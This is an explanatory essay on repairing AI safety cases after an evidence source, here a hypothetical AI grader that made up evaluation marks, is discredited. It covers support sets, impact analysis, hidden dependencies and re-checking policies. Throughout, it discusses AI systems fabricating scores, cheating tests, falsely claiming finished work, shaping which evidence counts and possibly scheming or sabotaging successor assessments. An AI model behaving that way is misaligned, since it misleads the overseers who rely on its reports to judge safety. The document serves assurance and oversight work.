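### A flawed tool in a reactor safety case

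Kelly and McDermid demonstrate the method on part of the safety argument for a computer-based nuclear reactor control system. The trip system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong, has to respond in under 5 seconds. Four subgoals sit beneath that goal:

- Static analysis, which works out timings from the code without running it, puts the worst-case response at 2.7 seconds.
- The slowest response measured in tests was 2.4 seconds.
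- The design is simple enough that the response time has an upper limit, which timing tests or code analysis can readily establish.
- The system will detect excessive or infinite loops in its own program.

One goal under the static analysis subgoal is that the analysis found the slowest path through the code, with the timing results cited as evidence. Another is that engineers have determined the input and output delays. Two assumptions also apply: the times for individual instructions are correct, and so are the times for converting signals and producing output.

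After the safety argument has been accepted, someone discovers a flaw in the static analysis tool. The engineer looks through the solutions, context items and top requirement, finds that the flaw calls the timing results into question, and crosses them out. This casts doubt on the goal about the slowest path, then on the 2.7-second subgoal, and potentially on the 5-second goal.

It can stop there because the test result still supports the 5-second goal. Kelly and McDermid rely on that result because testing is a different kind of evidence from static analysis and because 2.4 seconds leaves a margin of 2.6 seconds. The margin is important because 2.4 seconds is only the slowest response measured. The true worst case could be slower, but it would have to take more than twice as long to break the limit.

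The test result can still be used only if the flawed tool had no part in producing it. If the testers had used the tool to find the slowest path and then timed that path, the 2.4 seconds would be in doubt too. The diagram would not show this dependence, because GSN has no arrow from one evidence item to another.

The engineer could accept a weaker argument or postpone the repair. Kelly and McDermid think the best repair is probably to redo the analysis with a corrected tool, since only the tool was faulty. The engineer first checks whether this would disturb any other part of the argument. It wouldn't, but the check is a reminder that the new analysis also needs correct instruction times.

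The repair then proceeds from the top down. Kelly and McDermid suppose that the new worst case is 2.9 seconds:

1. The 5-second goal stands as it is, because 2.9 is still less than 5.
2. The subgoal that gave 2.7 seconds must now give 2.9.
3. The goal about the slowest path does not mention a figure, so its wording stays the same.
4. The solution must cite the new results.

A like-for-like repair is less attractive when the faulty tool is an AI that made up its results. Engineers can find a bug in a timing tool, fix it and test the fix, but a developer may never learn why an AI grader made up scores.

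### Support sets

The reactor engineer could see that a second line of support remained. In a larger case, where many claims share evidence, finding the remaining support requires a calculation, and early artificial intelligence research provides one. *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) concerns programs that solve problems, such as finding the faulty component in an electronic circuit. A truth maintenance system, or TMS, records why such a program reached each of its conclusions. Earlier systems recorded the immediate reasons for a conclusion. De Kleer's system also labels each conclusion with every set of starting assumptions from which it follows.

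De Kleer's idea carries over easily to safety cases, though he did not write about them. The starting assumptions become the safety case's evidence items and assumptions. Each set in a claim's label becomes a support set, a group of items that is enough to support the claim but would not be if any item were removed. A claim is still supported after a source is lost if at least one of its support sets contains nothing from that source.

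The algorithm builds the sets from the bottom of the case upwards:

1. Give every evidence item and assumption one support set, containing only itself.
2. For each way of supporting a claim, take one support set from each thing that this way requires and merge them. Do this for every possible combination.
3. Put the results for all the ways of supporting the claim in one list.
4. Delete any set that contains the whole of another set, because it has members it does not need. Also delete any set whose members are known to contradict one another.
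5. If the claim's list has changed, recalculate the claims that rest on it. Stop when no list changes.

In symbols, the list for a claim c is

L(c) = min ⋃ₖ { S₁ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ : Sᵢ ∈ L(aₖᵢ) }

where k runs over the different ways of supporting c, the k-th way requires the items aₖ₁ to aₖₙ, and "min" stands for the deletions in step 4. If a claim needs two reports together, it has one way of being supported, which requires two items. If either report would do, it has two ways, each requiring one item.

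The running example gives a graph of six nodes. E1 is the biological weapons evaluation report, E2 the red-team report and E3 the cyber evaluation report. Claim A depends on E1 and E2, claim B depends on E3, and the top claim T requires both A and B.

If either report is enough for claim A, A's support sets are {E1} and {E2}. B's only support set is {E3}. Merging each of A's sets with B's gives T the support sets {E1, E3} and {E2, E3}. If A instead needs both reports, perhaps because the red-teamers tried only a few kinds of request, its only support set is {E1, E2}, and T's is {E1, E2, E3}.

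The grader marked the answers behind E1 and E3, so the developer removes every set that contains either of them. A still has {E2} as support if either report is enough, but it has no support if both are necessary. T is unsupported in both cases because B has lost its only evidence.

People then mark the cyber evaluation again from scratch, which produces a new report, E4. Only the lists for B and T need recalculating. The table shows the position after this:

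| Claim | Support sets if either report is enough for A | Left without the grader | Support sets if A needs both reports | Left without the grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | {E1}, {E2} | {E2} | {E1, E2} | none |
| B | {E3}, {E4} | {E4} | {E3}, {E4} | {E4} |
| T | {E1, E3}, {E1, E4}, {E2, E3}, {E2, E4} | {E2, E4} | {E1, E2, E3}, {E1, E2, E4} | none |

With the same evidence and the same discovery, the top claim survives if either report alone is enough to support claim A, and fails if A needs both. Survival means only that some support remains. It doesn't establish that the red-team report is strong enough to support A, which requires a separate judgement.

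The example leaves out the side claim that the red lines cover every route to a disaster. This claim would belong to all of T's support sets. If the discredited AI had drawn up the list of routes, T would lose every set, and even months of people re-marking answers would not restore T.

De Kleer also describes a way to withdraw a step of reasoning. The program's designer attaches an extra assumption to the step in advance, and contradicting that assumption removes every set that depends on it. The shared side claim from the previous section, "marks by grader G 2.1 are accurate", can serve as this assumption. If we call it g, the set {E1} becomes {E1, g} and {E3} becomes {E3, g}, and rejecting g removes both. Deleting the steps themselves would take much more work, because the program would have to recalculate everything that followed from them.

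The lists remain useful while the scope of the defeater is changing. Suppose an investigator suspects that the red-teamers used the same grader to decide which of their attempts had succeeded. The developer can see the effect by also removing the sets that contain E2, without recalculating anything. Claim A would then have no support under either reading.

The algorithm also handles circular support correctly. Suppose the only reason to trust a monitoring AI is an evaluation, and the only reason to trust that evaluation is that the monitor found nothing wrong with it. The algorithm gives neither claim a support set, because no evidence enters the loop from outside. Someone who only followed the arrows might count each claim as support for the other.

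The main drawback is that the lists can become very long. If a top claim needs ten subclaims and each has three alternative pieces of evidence, the top claim has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, support sets. De Kleer considered his system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because it seldom has to process more than a fraction of the possible combinations in real problems. A developer who only wants to know whether a claim still has support without one particular source doesn't need the lists, and can instead mark that source's items as unavailable and work upwards through the argument once.

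Support sets can also help a developer choose replacement evidence. *Assurance Envelopes for Autonomous Coding Agents* (2026) addresses the related problem of selecting the cheapest sufficient evidence for a software change made by an AI agent. If each item covers its claims independently, this is the weighted set cover problem, which has long had good approximate methods. The cheapest set is useful here only if the developer first excludes all evidence from the discredited source.

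### When the diagram does not distinguish "all" from "any"

The algorithm's input must specify whether a claim requires all the items beneath it or only one. GSN diagrams often leave this out because the arrows look the same in both cases.

Two of Kelly and McDermid's diagrams illustrate the difficulty. In one, the claim that a control system is safe rests on two goals, presumably both necessary: that engineers have dealt with all the identified hazards, and that they developed the software to a suitable standard. In the other, the claim that a certain hazard cannot occur rests on a formal analysis and on extensive rig testing, either of which is meant to be sufficient. A careful reader can work this out from a box in the second diagram that contains the words "Argument based upon diverse forms of evidence", but software is likely to miss it because the information is only in the wording.

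The reactor diagram lacks even that clue. The four subgoals can't each be enough on their own, because detecting infinite loops doesn't prove that the system responds within 5 seconds. They can't all be necessary either, because the flawed tool would then leave the 5-second goal unsupported, and Kelly and McDermid conclude that it does not. It makes most sense to treat the simple design as necessary, because it allows a measured or calculated time to stand for the worst case, and to let either the static analysis or the tests supply that time. This gives two main support sets, {design, static analysis} and {design, tests}, and losing the tool leaves the second. Kelly and McDermid don't spell this out, and another engineer might also count loop detection as necessary.

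When the diagram doesn't show whether a claim needs all the items beneath it or just one, it makes sense to assume it needs all of them until someone explains why fewer would do. If that assumption is wrong, the engineer will raise a false alarm and may stop work that is still well supported. Wrongly assuming that any one item is enough will leave a claim in place with only part of the support it needs, which is much worse when the risk is catastrophic.

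Ideally that explanation was written before the discovery. Once claim A is in doubt, people who want to keep the model on sale have a strong motive to decide that the red-team report was always enough by itself. The status rules of Assurance 2.0 make this harder, since the author would have to rewrite the argument to rely on the red-team report alone.

### What software can do

Kelly and McDermid built their rules into a program called the Safety Argument Manager and considered such support vital for all but trivially simple cases. The program lists every element that a challenge could affect, and the engineer decides which paths to follow. Later researchers have tried to automate more of the work.

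*Safety Case Impact Assessment in Automotive Software Systems* (Kokaly, Salay and colleagues, 2017) describes GSN-IA, an algorithm that gives every element of a GSN safety case one of three labels after the system changes. "Revise" means the content may have to change, "recheck" means the content can stay but may no longer be true or valid, and "reuse" means the change does not affect the element. The algorithm compares models of the system before and after the change, identifies which parts of the system the change could affect, and follows recorded links from those parts into the safety case. It then continues up through the argument until it finds nothing more to mark.

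Kokaly and colleagues tried GSN-IA on a car's power sliding door, which must not open or close while the car is moving faster than 15 km/h. The new design removes a redundant switch that cut the power above that speed. GSN-IA labels the four goals that mention the switch, and the four solutions beneath them, "revise". It labels another four elements "recheck".

When an AI grader is found to have made up marks, the product does not change, so the models before and after would be identical and GSN-IA would label everything "reuse". To avoid this, the developer has to enter the evaluation reports as changed items, which seems workable because the collection of models can include test results. GSN-IA would then label E1 and E3 "revise" and claims A, B and T "recheck".

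Before doing that, the developer must know which reports the grader marked. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (Jaradat, Graydon and Bate, 2014) proposes attaching an input manifest to every evidence item, listing the inputs that produced it and their versions. Software could then search the manifests for anything based on an old version. If the manifests also listed the AI systems involved, a search for "grader G, version 2.1" would return every report it had marked. The search would have to specify the exact version, because a discredited grader may well be the newest one and a search for old versions would miss it. Jaradat and colleagues had not implemented the idea or studied whether it was practical.

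Another program, the Evidential Tool Bus, finds the affected parts of an argument and reruns them. Sorokin, Bouchekir and colleagues (2024) used it on an automatic car-parking system in *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus*. They wrote the safety argument as rules in Datalog, a simple logic programming language. Under each rule, a goal holds if all its listed subgoals hold. Alternatives can be written as separate rules for the same goal, so the language explicitly distinguishes "all" from "any".

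When an input changes, the program separates the goals that the change affects directly from those it might affect indirectly. In one example, the requirements for the parking system change. The program always reruns the goals for checking the requirements and translating them into formal specifications, along with the goals above them. It reruns the goals about the car's perception, planning and steering only if the first round produces a different result. This saves a lot of computing when a small change turns out not to matter.

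Rechecking only the parts of the argument affected by changed results could be harmful after an AI has been discredited. If the first round uses the same grader, it may well return the same marks, and the program would then detect no change and leave the rest of the argument alone. The developer therefore has to replace the grader before rerunning anything. Sorokin and colleagues also note that people still have to write and check the rules by hand, which the team found manageable for simple arguments. In their example, they did not examine how far to trust the individual results, such as whether the testing tool had found all the failures.

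*Safety Case Maintenance*, a review by Cârlan, Gallina and Soima of 65 papers published between 2000 and 2020, found 26 approaches to keeping a safety case up to date. With few exceptions, the approaches marked elements that a change had not really affected, and the exceptions worked only for specific kinds of change or system. Fifteen of the 26 found the elements directly affected by a change but did not trace the effects through the rest of the argument. Only two tried to quantify the impact. According to the review, engineers in industry were still doing all of this work by hand.

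Cârlan and colleagues found no approach that dealt with a change in contextual assumptions. An engineer had to manually check the entire argument that depended on the assumption. Kelly and McDermid's context rule identifies what to check but doesn't shorten the list. A developer whose discredited AI wrote the threat model or the description of how customers use the product should therefore expect a lot of manual work.

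Some of the excess rechecking comes from treating a goal that needs only one of its subgoals as if it needed all of them. Kokaly and colleagues suggest that if any one of several subgoals is enough, and at least one is unaffected, the goal above does not need rechecking. They note that this works only if the people writing the safety case choose from a fixed set of known strategies, rather than describing strategies in ordinary language. They also note that the goal above may deserve less confidence even though it is still true, and that their labels do not record this.

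Finer links between the system and the safety case also reduce the work. In the sliding door example, Kokaly and colleagues assume that revising something takes 2 units of work and rechecking it takes 1. With the original labels, the total is 48 units. If the links point to individual phrases, such as "redundant switch", an engineer can revise only those phrases, and the total falls to 28. The units are invented and the example is small, so the figures are not an estimate of how much work a real developer would save.

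Missing an affected element is worse than marking one needlessly, because an oversight could lead to an accident. Shahin, Kokaly and Chechik (2021) make this point about bugs in impact-analysis software in *Towards Certified Analysis of Software Product Line Safety Cases*. They rewrote GSN-IA in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, extended it to whole families of products, and proved that the extended version gives the same results as running the original on each product separately. The proof cannot show that the recorded links are complete, and an algorithm that follows links will miss any dependency that nobody recorded.

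Newer methods still leave much of the checking to people. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes approaches that look for affected elements using machine learning or natural language processing, and one by Annable and colleagues in which people inspect the results to remove false positives. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes estimating the effort needed to regenerate the evidence for each affected goal, so that software can handle the goals that need little effort and people can concentrate on the complex or high-impact ones. After a discovery like the one about the grader, effort should not be the only criterion, because the work that went wrong, marking 100 answers, takes little effort to automate.

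## Finding dependencies the argument does not record

Tracing methods follow the links someone drew, and a GSN diagram has no arrows between evidence items. Kelly and McDermid list this among the main limitations of their own method and illustrate it with two standard analyses. A Failure Modes and Effects Analysis lists how each component can fail and how often. A fault tree uses those rates to calculate how likely a hazard is, so it will be wrong if the rates are wrong.

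Kelly and McDermid tell engineers to resolve these effects before tracing a challenge through the diagram, and to record links between evidence items in a separate data model. A developer who has already traced the challenge must do it again after finding a new link. The result can change completely, as it would for claim A if the red-teamers had relied on grader G.

### A checklist of hidden links

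The table lists six ways an evidence item can depend on an AI not named on its title page. The examples are invented.

| Hidden link | Example | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Test code and harness | G wrote the script that runs the biological weapons evaluation. The script cuts long answers short, so complete protocols look incomplete. | Does the script give the right result on cases whose answers people already know? |
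| Automated grader | The red-teamers wrote their own attacks, but G judged which ones had worked. | Who or what decided each pass and fail, and what did the human reviewers never see? |
| Metric | G proposed counting an answer as dangerous only if it contains every step of a protocol. | Could the model become more dangerous without this number moving? |
| Labelled data | G labelled the messages that trained the traffic monitor. | What did this component learn from, and who labelled it? |
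| Selection of results | G ran the cyber evaluation with eight different prompts and reported three. | How many runs are on the server, and how many are in the report? |
| Wording of the argument | G drafted claim A to cover help for novices, but the red line also covers help for trained biologists. | Would someone who had read only the red line and the evidence have written this claim? |

People should ask these questions about every evidence item, including those with only human names on them. The answers should come from records that the source could not edit, such as version-control history, access logs and bills for model use.

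The UK AI Security Institute's sabotage study shows how easily such links arise. Souly and colleagues explain that Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the scenarios, played the human users and made up the output of the tools that the tested models called. Any error in how it simulated a file system could therefore affect every transcript.

Sonnet 4.5 also influenced which results counted. It often rewound a conversation and tried a different approach when the tested model refused or suspected a test, so one scenario could produce several branches. Souly and colleagues therefore reported separate figures for the last branch, for any branch, and for the average over all branches. Models generally mentioned testing less in the last branch, because Sonnet 4.5 tended to abandon branches where the suspicion was strong. If they had reported only the last-branch figure, Sonnet 4.5 would have chosen the evidence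 without anyone having asked it to.

Human review doesn't always remove the dependence on an AI grader. In the same study, people checked the transcripts that the grader had flagged. This kind of check can expose false alarms but not sabotage that the grader missed.

A bad metric can spread further than a bad grader because other researchers adopt it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, expect AI agents to move from optimising against human-designed metrics to designing their own. A flaw in an agent's metric would affect all later work that optimises against that metric, and that work might never mention the agent.

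A safety case can also contain numbers that have no evidence item of their own. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) propose estimating the probability that individual claims are true with a variant of the Delphi method, in which language models act as the entire panel of experts and make estimates over several rounds. They value this method for being reproducible and more transparent than human judgement, but a developer who adopted it would have AI-produced probabilities throughout the argument.

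The wording of the argument is probably the hardest dependency to spot, because it can all be true. An AI may also have reviewed the wording. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) proposes using language models to review GSN safety cases automatically. According to the paper, no earlier work on automating assurance had explored this.

The answers to the test questions can go into a second diagram, with an arrow from each script, dataset and AI version to whatever it was used to make. The developer can then add everything upstream of an evidence item to its support sets and repeat the tracing. AI systems contribute to nearly every document in a company that builds them, so the developer needs a cut-off. A sensible one is to record a contribution only if it could have changed the result without anyone noticing. The developer would record an AI's summary of 500 transcripts, for example, but not its spelling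 corrections to a report if someone had compared the two versions.

### Refutations that the source wrote

People tend to stop looking at a defeater once somebody has refuted it, even if it stays in the case as commentary, as a summary of Assurance 2.0 from the research institute SRI allows. But the refutation is itself an argument, with its own claims and evidence, and an AI may have written it.

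Suppose that in March a reviewer objected to the red-team report. The red-teamers had tested the model before its last round of training, so their failure to get dangerous help might not apply to the version on sale. Grader G ran both versions on the same questions and reported that they performed alike, and the developer marked the defeater as refuted. G had no part in the red-teaming itself, which people carried out and judged. In May, the discovery of the made-up marks has the following effects:

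1. The developer can no longer accept G's comparison of the two versions.
2. The claim that the versions perform alike becomes unsupported.
3. The defeater has lost its refutation and becomes an open doubt again.
4. The doubt makes the claim directly above the red-team report unsupported, and then claim A.

The red-team report seemed to be the only item unaffected by the discovery. It may be entirely accurate, and the discredited AI had no part in producing it, but the developer can't use it until someone answers the reviewer's objection again. An engineer who crosses out G's reports and follows the arrows in the main argument will miss this, especially if the diagram hides refuted defeaters.

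A reopened defeater is only a doubt. The last round of training may not have changed the model's knowledge of biology. To check, people could repeat the comparison and mark the answers themselves. Until they do, the old refutation shouldn't be given any weight just because nobody objected to it in the two months it was on file.

Defeaters that the developer accepted as residual risks need the same treatment if the source estimated how likely or how serious the risk was. Defeaters that the source helped to sustain are also worth checking, because it may have led people to discard a sound report. That mistake is less dangerous, but recovering the report could be useful now.

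Gohar and colleagues think a written rationale is especially important when a team dismisses a defeater, because reviewers can then audit the reasoning. A developer who has kept Defeater Cards can search the cards' "Automated" field for G. The cards also have room for conditions that should prompt a fresh look, and the developer could add loss of trust in the tool that cleared the defeater. Gohar and colleagues also warn that one defeater can affect several parts of an argument and trigger others elsewhere, so the developer has to continue the search from each defeater that reopens.

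If many defeaters reopen at once, someone has to decide which to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues suggest weighing how much each defeater could reduce confidence in the top claim, whether it threatens the logic of the argument, how likely it is to be right, and how much effort it would take to resolve. The likelihood that a defeater is right needs a fresh estimate once the AI is discredited, because any earlier estimate assumed that the refutation was honest and may itself have come from an AI.

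### When the source ran the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* manifesto (2020) requires a comprehensive search for defeaters and calls for documenting it in the safety case, much as engineers log hazards. If the discredited AI ran that search, a short list of defeaters is weak evidence that few exist. Refuting every defeater on the list is persuasive only if the search would have found any others. This problem affects the whole argument because the search was supposed to cover all of it.

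Early studies suggested that language models could be quite good at this work. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the claims from two safety cases, one claim at a time. One case was for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own beams, and the other was for a drone's battery. Human analysts had written 123 defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) for these cases. GPT-3.5 fully identified more than half of them, partly identified more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. It also produced five plausible new defeaters for the drone, including one about having to avoid birds.

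The 17 defeaters GPT-3.5 missed are more relevant here. It struggled with doubts that questioned an unstated assumption, and unstated assumptions are what the developer most needs to find after a source has been discredited. For example, one claim about the collider relied on detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, but GPT-3.5 did not. Current models are far more capable, so GPT-3.5's miss rate is weak evidence of theirs.

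Some of the other evidence is weaker than it sounds. Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 Turbo 22 questions to test its knowledge of a notation for defeaters and its ability to write sample ones. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases*, they reported that the model was highly proficient, with an average rating of 1.4 on a scale from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect). They left finding defeaters in a real safety case for later work.

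More recent research assesses the doubts that AI systems produce. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, used 171 AI-generated defeaters from a 2024 study of the collider and a car's adaptive cruise control. Two safety experts had scored each defeater on whether it specified a flaw, located it in the argument and gave a reason. Their agreement was poor, with Cohen's kappa ranging from −0.02 to 0.44, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa was lowest for the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, where the experts gave the same score to 42 out of 75.

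Rohlinger and colleagues responded by training software to do the scoring, using the defeaters on which the experts agreed, and reported an average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.84. This might make scoring more consistent, but the result is weaker evidence of how well the software would score contentious defeaters, and a well-formed doubt can still be wrong. The software would also add another hidden dependency, because if one AI proposes the doubts and another filters them, the second may discard an important doubt before anyone sees it.

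None of these three studies tested whether a model would withhold a doubt it had found, or raise one about evidence it had produced itself. If the discredited AI searched for defeaters, the developer should therefore have people repeat the search. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company, since developers have blind spots about their own systems. The manifesto suggests writing a countercase, which is a safety case for the opposite of the top claim. A countercase suits this situation because the people writing it can start from the ways the model could cause a disaster, without looking at the AI's list of doubts. Those doubts are still worth checking, because an unreliable AI can raise a sound objection.

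### Models that supply the evidence for their successors

The longest unrecorded dependencies link one model's safety case to the next. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, examine a plan that several researchers have proposed in some form. An AI agent, Agent N, works with human researchers to produce evidence about its successor, Agent N+1. They combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. Over time, the agents do a growing share of the research.

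Bowkis and colleagues argue that this plan could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment even if no agent is scheming. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can't measure alignment directly, because that would mean putting an advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watching what it did. They have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, and judge what the results imply.
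2. That judgement has no clear criteria for success, and people are systematically bad at it. So is the judgement of how far different pieces of evidence depend on one another.
3. Agents trained on human feedback learn to produce work that people approve of. The errors that remain will tend to be the ones that reviewers miss.
4. In most sciences later work exposes such errors. Here, an overoptimistic assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone found the mistake.

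Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch than human researchers' mistakes. Agents can produce much more work than people have time to review, and some of it may eventually rest on arguments that people can't follow. Agents also make errors that no human would think to look for. For example, one might name a test file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test what the researchers were testing for.

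Even if each piece of research is sound within its stated uncertainty, an assessment that combines them can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that Agent N has written ten papers, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. If the papers are treated as independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may assume the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the "persona selection model". If that theory is wrong, all ten could fail together, and the true probability of scheming is much higher than the assessment suggests.

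Doubts about different papers can be connected in three ways. The agents share weights, training data and training processes; for example, agents trained against the same reward model inherit its biases. Human reviewers share biases. The research shares methods and assumptions. Some connections are easy to see, as when two papers use the same technique, but checking papers in pairs won't find them all, because some appear only when three or more papers are considered together. If two fair coins are tossed and a third is set to heads only when the first two match, any two of the coins are independent, but together they determine the third.

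Having an agent pick a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement of which papers matter. This is the selection link from the checklist on a much larger scale.

The argument is mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for impossible coding tasks as signs of the problem. On these tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. They concede that many of current models' errors are relatively easy to catch. They don't estimate how often an assessment would go wrong or show that this has happened in a real safety case.

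The paper also explicitly sets sabotage aside as a separate way the plan could fail, along with the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next model. So it isn't evidence that AI agents falsify safety research. It matters to a developer with a discredited source because showing that the source was honest would not make its reports independent of one another. If the source did falsify results on purpose, copies of it could share an aim as well as a blind spot, and the reports would be even more closely connected.

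### How distrust reaches later models

Suppose the developer in the running example used grader G to assess Model 4, and then used Model 4 to assess Model 5. A search of Model 5's safety case for G finds nothing. But that case depends on a side claim that Model 4's reports are accurate. The side claim rests on Model 4's own safety case, which contains G's marks. Once the developer rejects those marks, Model 4's case loses support, and so do the side claim and Model 5's case.

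Dependencies can also arise through training. If G labelled some of Model 4's training data, Model 4 may have learned G's errors, and a search for reports that G wrote wouldn't reveal this. Reassessing Model 4 without relying on G's work would replace the discredited evidence, but it wouldn't remove any errors the model had learned, so the assessors would have to look for those errors specifically.

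Some doubt also falls on whoever judged G fit to mark evaluations, and on any earlier model that helped. That judgement was wrong, or at least incomplete, and whoever made it may have approved other models in the same way.

Parts of such a chain already exist at Anthropic, whose models help to build and assess their successors.

### Why a sibling is a doubtful checker

Models from the same family often make the same mistakes. This is a problem for a developer with hundreds of suspect reports, who will be tempted to have another model check them, because the most convenient choice is a model from the same family.

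*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the most accurate model from each provider or family judged other models, using its own answers as the answer key. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it had made the same mistake.

The judges also underrated models more accurate than themselves. This could be dangerous when each model in a series evaluates the next. If an older model grades a biological weapons test using its own answers as the key, it will probably mark some of a more capable successor's correct answers as wrong, and the successor will look safer than it is.

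Switching to another company's model may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares AI judges on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two answers. The errors of frontier judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Frontier judges were more accurate than open-weight judges, but their mistakes were more often shared. Judges had fewer errors in common across the two groups than within either group, so pairing one from each might work better, with some loss of accuracy. The experiment does not identify why frontier judges err together.

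Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges on a panel were wrong about 51 of roughly 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong about fewer than one. The panel was equivalent to about two independent judges.

These three studies measured errors on benchmark questions, so they don't show whether a sibling would expose, overlook or cover up made-up results. A sibling can still help by pointing out suspicious entries, which a person can then check in the file. But its opinion that a report is clean shouldn't be enough to refute a defeater.

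## Re-checking each piece of evidence

Once the developer has listed everything the discredited source produced or influenced, including through hidden links, people have to decide what to do with each item. They can exclude all of it until someone has redone the work, or examine the items one by one and keep those that pass. Drug regulators and software developers have tried both policies.

### Excluding everything or examining each item

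The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has excluded everything at least twice. After a 2015 inspection raised concerns about data from Semler Research, an Indian company that ran drug studies for other firms, FDA told those firms to repeat the studies with a different company. It did this even though its review of side effects had found no serious safety concerns, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. In 2025, FDA rejected the data from all of Raptim Research's in vitro studies. The law firm Faegre Drinker reports that FDA had reviewed four studies and found that Raptim had reused skin samples from one donor and recorded them as another donor's.

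Exclusion works even if nobody can recognise a bad item. Someone who examines 40 suspect reports may well clear a false one, especially if the source falsified it deliberately and made it look normal. Redoing the work doesn't depend on spotting false reports, and it produces new evidence. It also removes the temptation to be lenient with a report that the developer badly needs.

The argument for examining each item is that a bad source may have done a lot of good work. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota sent flawed code changes to the Linux kernel under false names, as an experiment on its reviewers. When the group sent more poor changes in April 2021, the maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting its work and began a review of everything it had contributed. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust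 Incident* (2021) gives the results for 435 accepted changes:

| Finding | Changes |
|---|---|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already dealt with it | 25 |
| No longer relevant | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Removed at the author's request | 1 |

Most of the changes were bug fixes, so removing them all would have put many bugs back into the kernel. One change that the researchers had meant to be harmful turned out to be valid because they had misunderstood the code. The review took about two weeks and the help of many developers. A reader of LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021) counted 85 whom the board had thanked.

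These figures are a good reason to check changes before discarding them. But reviewers had accepted the 39 faulty changes the first time, so a second review may have missed others, and the board's own key describes the good ones only as "apparently correct". The figures also include no comparison with other contributors, so nobody can say whether 39 faults in 435 is unusually bad.

Readers of LWN, a news site for Linux developers, argued about the policy in the comments. One wanted to remove everything suspicious immediately, "even by association, until cleared", and another replied that you can't blindly remove 400 changes. An earlier LWN report contains a harsher view, that a change needs proof of its validity and that checking the proof may not be worth anyone's time. The developers took a middle course. According to a board member, they prepared removals, reviewed each one, and dropped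 the removal if the original change was sound.

FDA also combined the policies for Cetero, a Texas laboratory where inspections and an audit had found falsified documents and manipulated samples. FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* divides the laboratory's studies by date. Those from April 2005 to February 2008 had to be completely reanalyzed or repeated. Those from March 2008 to August 2009 were acceptable if an independent auditor went through all the raw electronic data under a plan FDA supplied, and the companies had to submit the audit reports whatever the outcome. FDA accepted the studies from September 2009 to June 2010 as they were. MedCity News reports that FDA did so on the basis of new information, some of it from Cetero. A developer should be wary of copying that step, because a discredited AI's account of when it became reliable is weak evidence.

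For a safety case, it seems best to exclude all the AI's evidence at first and readmit each item when people clear it. This matches the rule in Assurance 2.0 that an open doubt makes a claim unsupported. Items that nobody gets round to checking stay out under this policy, whereas they would stay in if evidence were kept until someone rejected it. If the top claim concerns a catastrophe, they should stay out.

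### Five classes of evidence

Pieces of evidence differ in how much their value depends on trusting their author, from not at all to almost entirely. The table sorts them into five classes, starting with the least dependent. The examples are invented.

| Class | Example | What to do | Sign of a bad re-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A proof that the sandbox blocks all outgoing traffic | Keep the proof, check it again by machine, and have people read the formal statement | The statement also comes out true for a sandbox that is known to leak |
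| Computation | The error bars on the cyber evaluation | Rerun it in a clean environment | The answer stays the same when someone changes the inputs |
| Measurement with raw records the source could not alter | Marks for 100 saved answers | Reanalyse the records | The new markers get answers wrong whose correct marks are already known |
| Judgement or summary | "The transcripts show no sign of scheming" | Redo it from the original material | Two people working separately reach different conclusions |
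| Report that a search found nothing | "We found no way round the safeguards" | Redo the search | The new search misses known problems that someone put there as a test |

A single report can contain several classes, and the developer should separate them. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, on which reasonable experts may disagree. They note that work that looks crisp often includes fuzzy decisions. For example, an AI that runs automated red-teaming has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret the results. Its saved transcripts may be usable even if its conclusions are unreliable.

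**Proofs.** A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a proof with a small program called a kernel, so the author's honesty matters much less than usual. But The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* separates the question of whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question of what the theorem means. It also puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones. The manual describes four checks, each stronger than the one before:

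1. Look for the blue ticks in the editor. They show that the kernel has accepted a proof of the theorem, but they appear even if the proof relies on another theorem that nobody has finished proving.
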